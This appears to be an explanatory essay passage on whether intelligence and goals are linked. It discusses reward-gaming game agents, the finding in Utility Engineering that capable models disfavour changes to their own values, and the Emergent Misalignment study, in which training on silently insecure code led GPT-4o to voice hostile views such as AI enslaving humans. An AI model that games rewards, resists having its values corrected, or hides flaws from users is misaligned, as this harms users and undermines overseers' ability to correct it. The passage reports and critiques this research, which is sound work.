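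The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that someone who accepts a practical version of the orthogonality thesis can't believe that education and knowledge make people morally better. One reply in the discussion of the same post is that knowledge helps people reach their goals, and most people already have some moral goals, such as reducing the suffering of those around them. Education might therefore make most people morally better without doing the same for a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips.

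The philosopher Peter Railton suggests a closer connection, in which learning to respond properly to evidence and to what matters morally may depend on each other. He points to the mental deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, training a machine to be highly intelligent might tend to make it moral as well. Dung rightly replies that understanding morality is different from caring about it, but the two could still develop together in practice. Railton's suggestion is about what we are likely to get when we build intelligent machines, so evidence about real systems should help to test it.

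Dung finds some evidence against the claim that a highly intelligent agent would give up a foolish goal in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what it does. He says engineers can train a system to become very good at getting almost any reward. Systems that play video games have sometimes become skilled at something pointless, such as going round in circles forever to collect points instead of playing the game as its designers intended. But Dung leaves open whether the same would be true of a system that could handle a wide range of difficult real-world tasks.

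### Values in language models

Language models learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing and can handle a wide range of tasks. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested what such models seem to value. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, and looked for numerical values that would explain its choices.

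More capable models had more coherent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the preferences checked for circularity were circular, like the coffee drinker's. The models' values also became more alike as they became more capable, and the more capable models gave lower ratings to outcomes in which their own values were greatly changed.

If this holds up, it is evidence against the claim that goals and intelligence are uncorrelated. The models could be converging on the truth, as a moral realist might hope, but similar training text and methods could explain the convergence just as well. The models also had some values that few people would defend. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed to value the lives of people from some countries more than the lives of people from others.

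The method has its own problems. The models had to pick one of the two outcomes, and Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that apparent preferences like the one about nationality depended heavily on this forced choice. When models could answer that the outcomes were equal, they often did. A model's answers about imaginary outcomes may also be a poor guide to what it would do.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, changed GPT-4o's apparent values by training it on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a request for code by writing code with security flaws, without warning the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a small set of questions they had selected, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. On a broader set of questions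 they had fixed in advance, the retrained model gave such answers about 6% of the time.

The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code to use in a security class. That model didn't become hostile, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the change. The apparent intention behind the code seems to matter.

This mainly concerns whether people could build intelligent agents with bad goals. A modest amount of retraining made the model much nastier without destroying its ability to write fluent answers. However, most of its answers were still harmless, and a model that talks about enslaving people may be imitating a villain rather than pursuing a goal. The researchers also changed the model from outside, so they didn't test whether an agent that reflected on a foolish goal would give it up.

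The way the hostility spread counts against the view that engineers could easily combine any goal with any other. Betley and colleagues trained the model only to write bad code, but it sometimes expressed a desire to rule the world. An engineer who tried to build a brilliant machine whose only goal was to intercept balls might find that it had other goals too.
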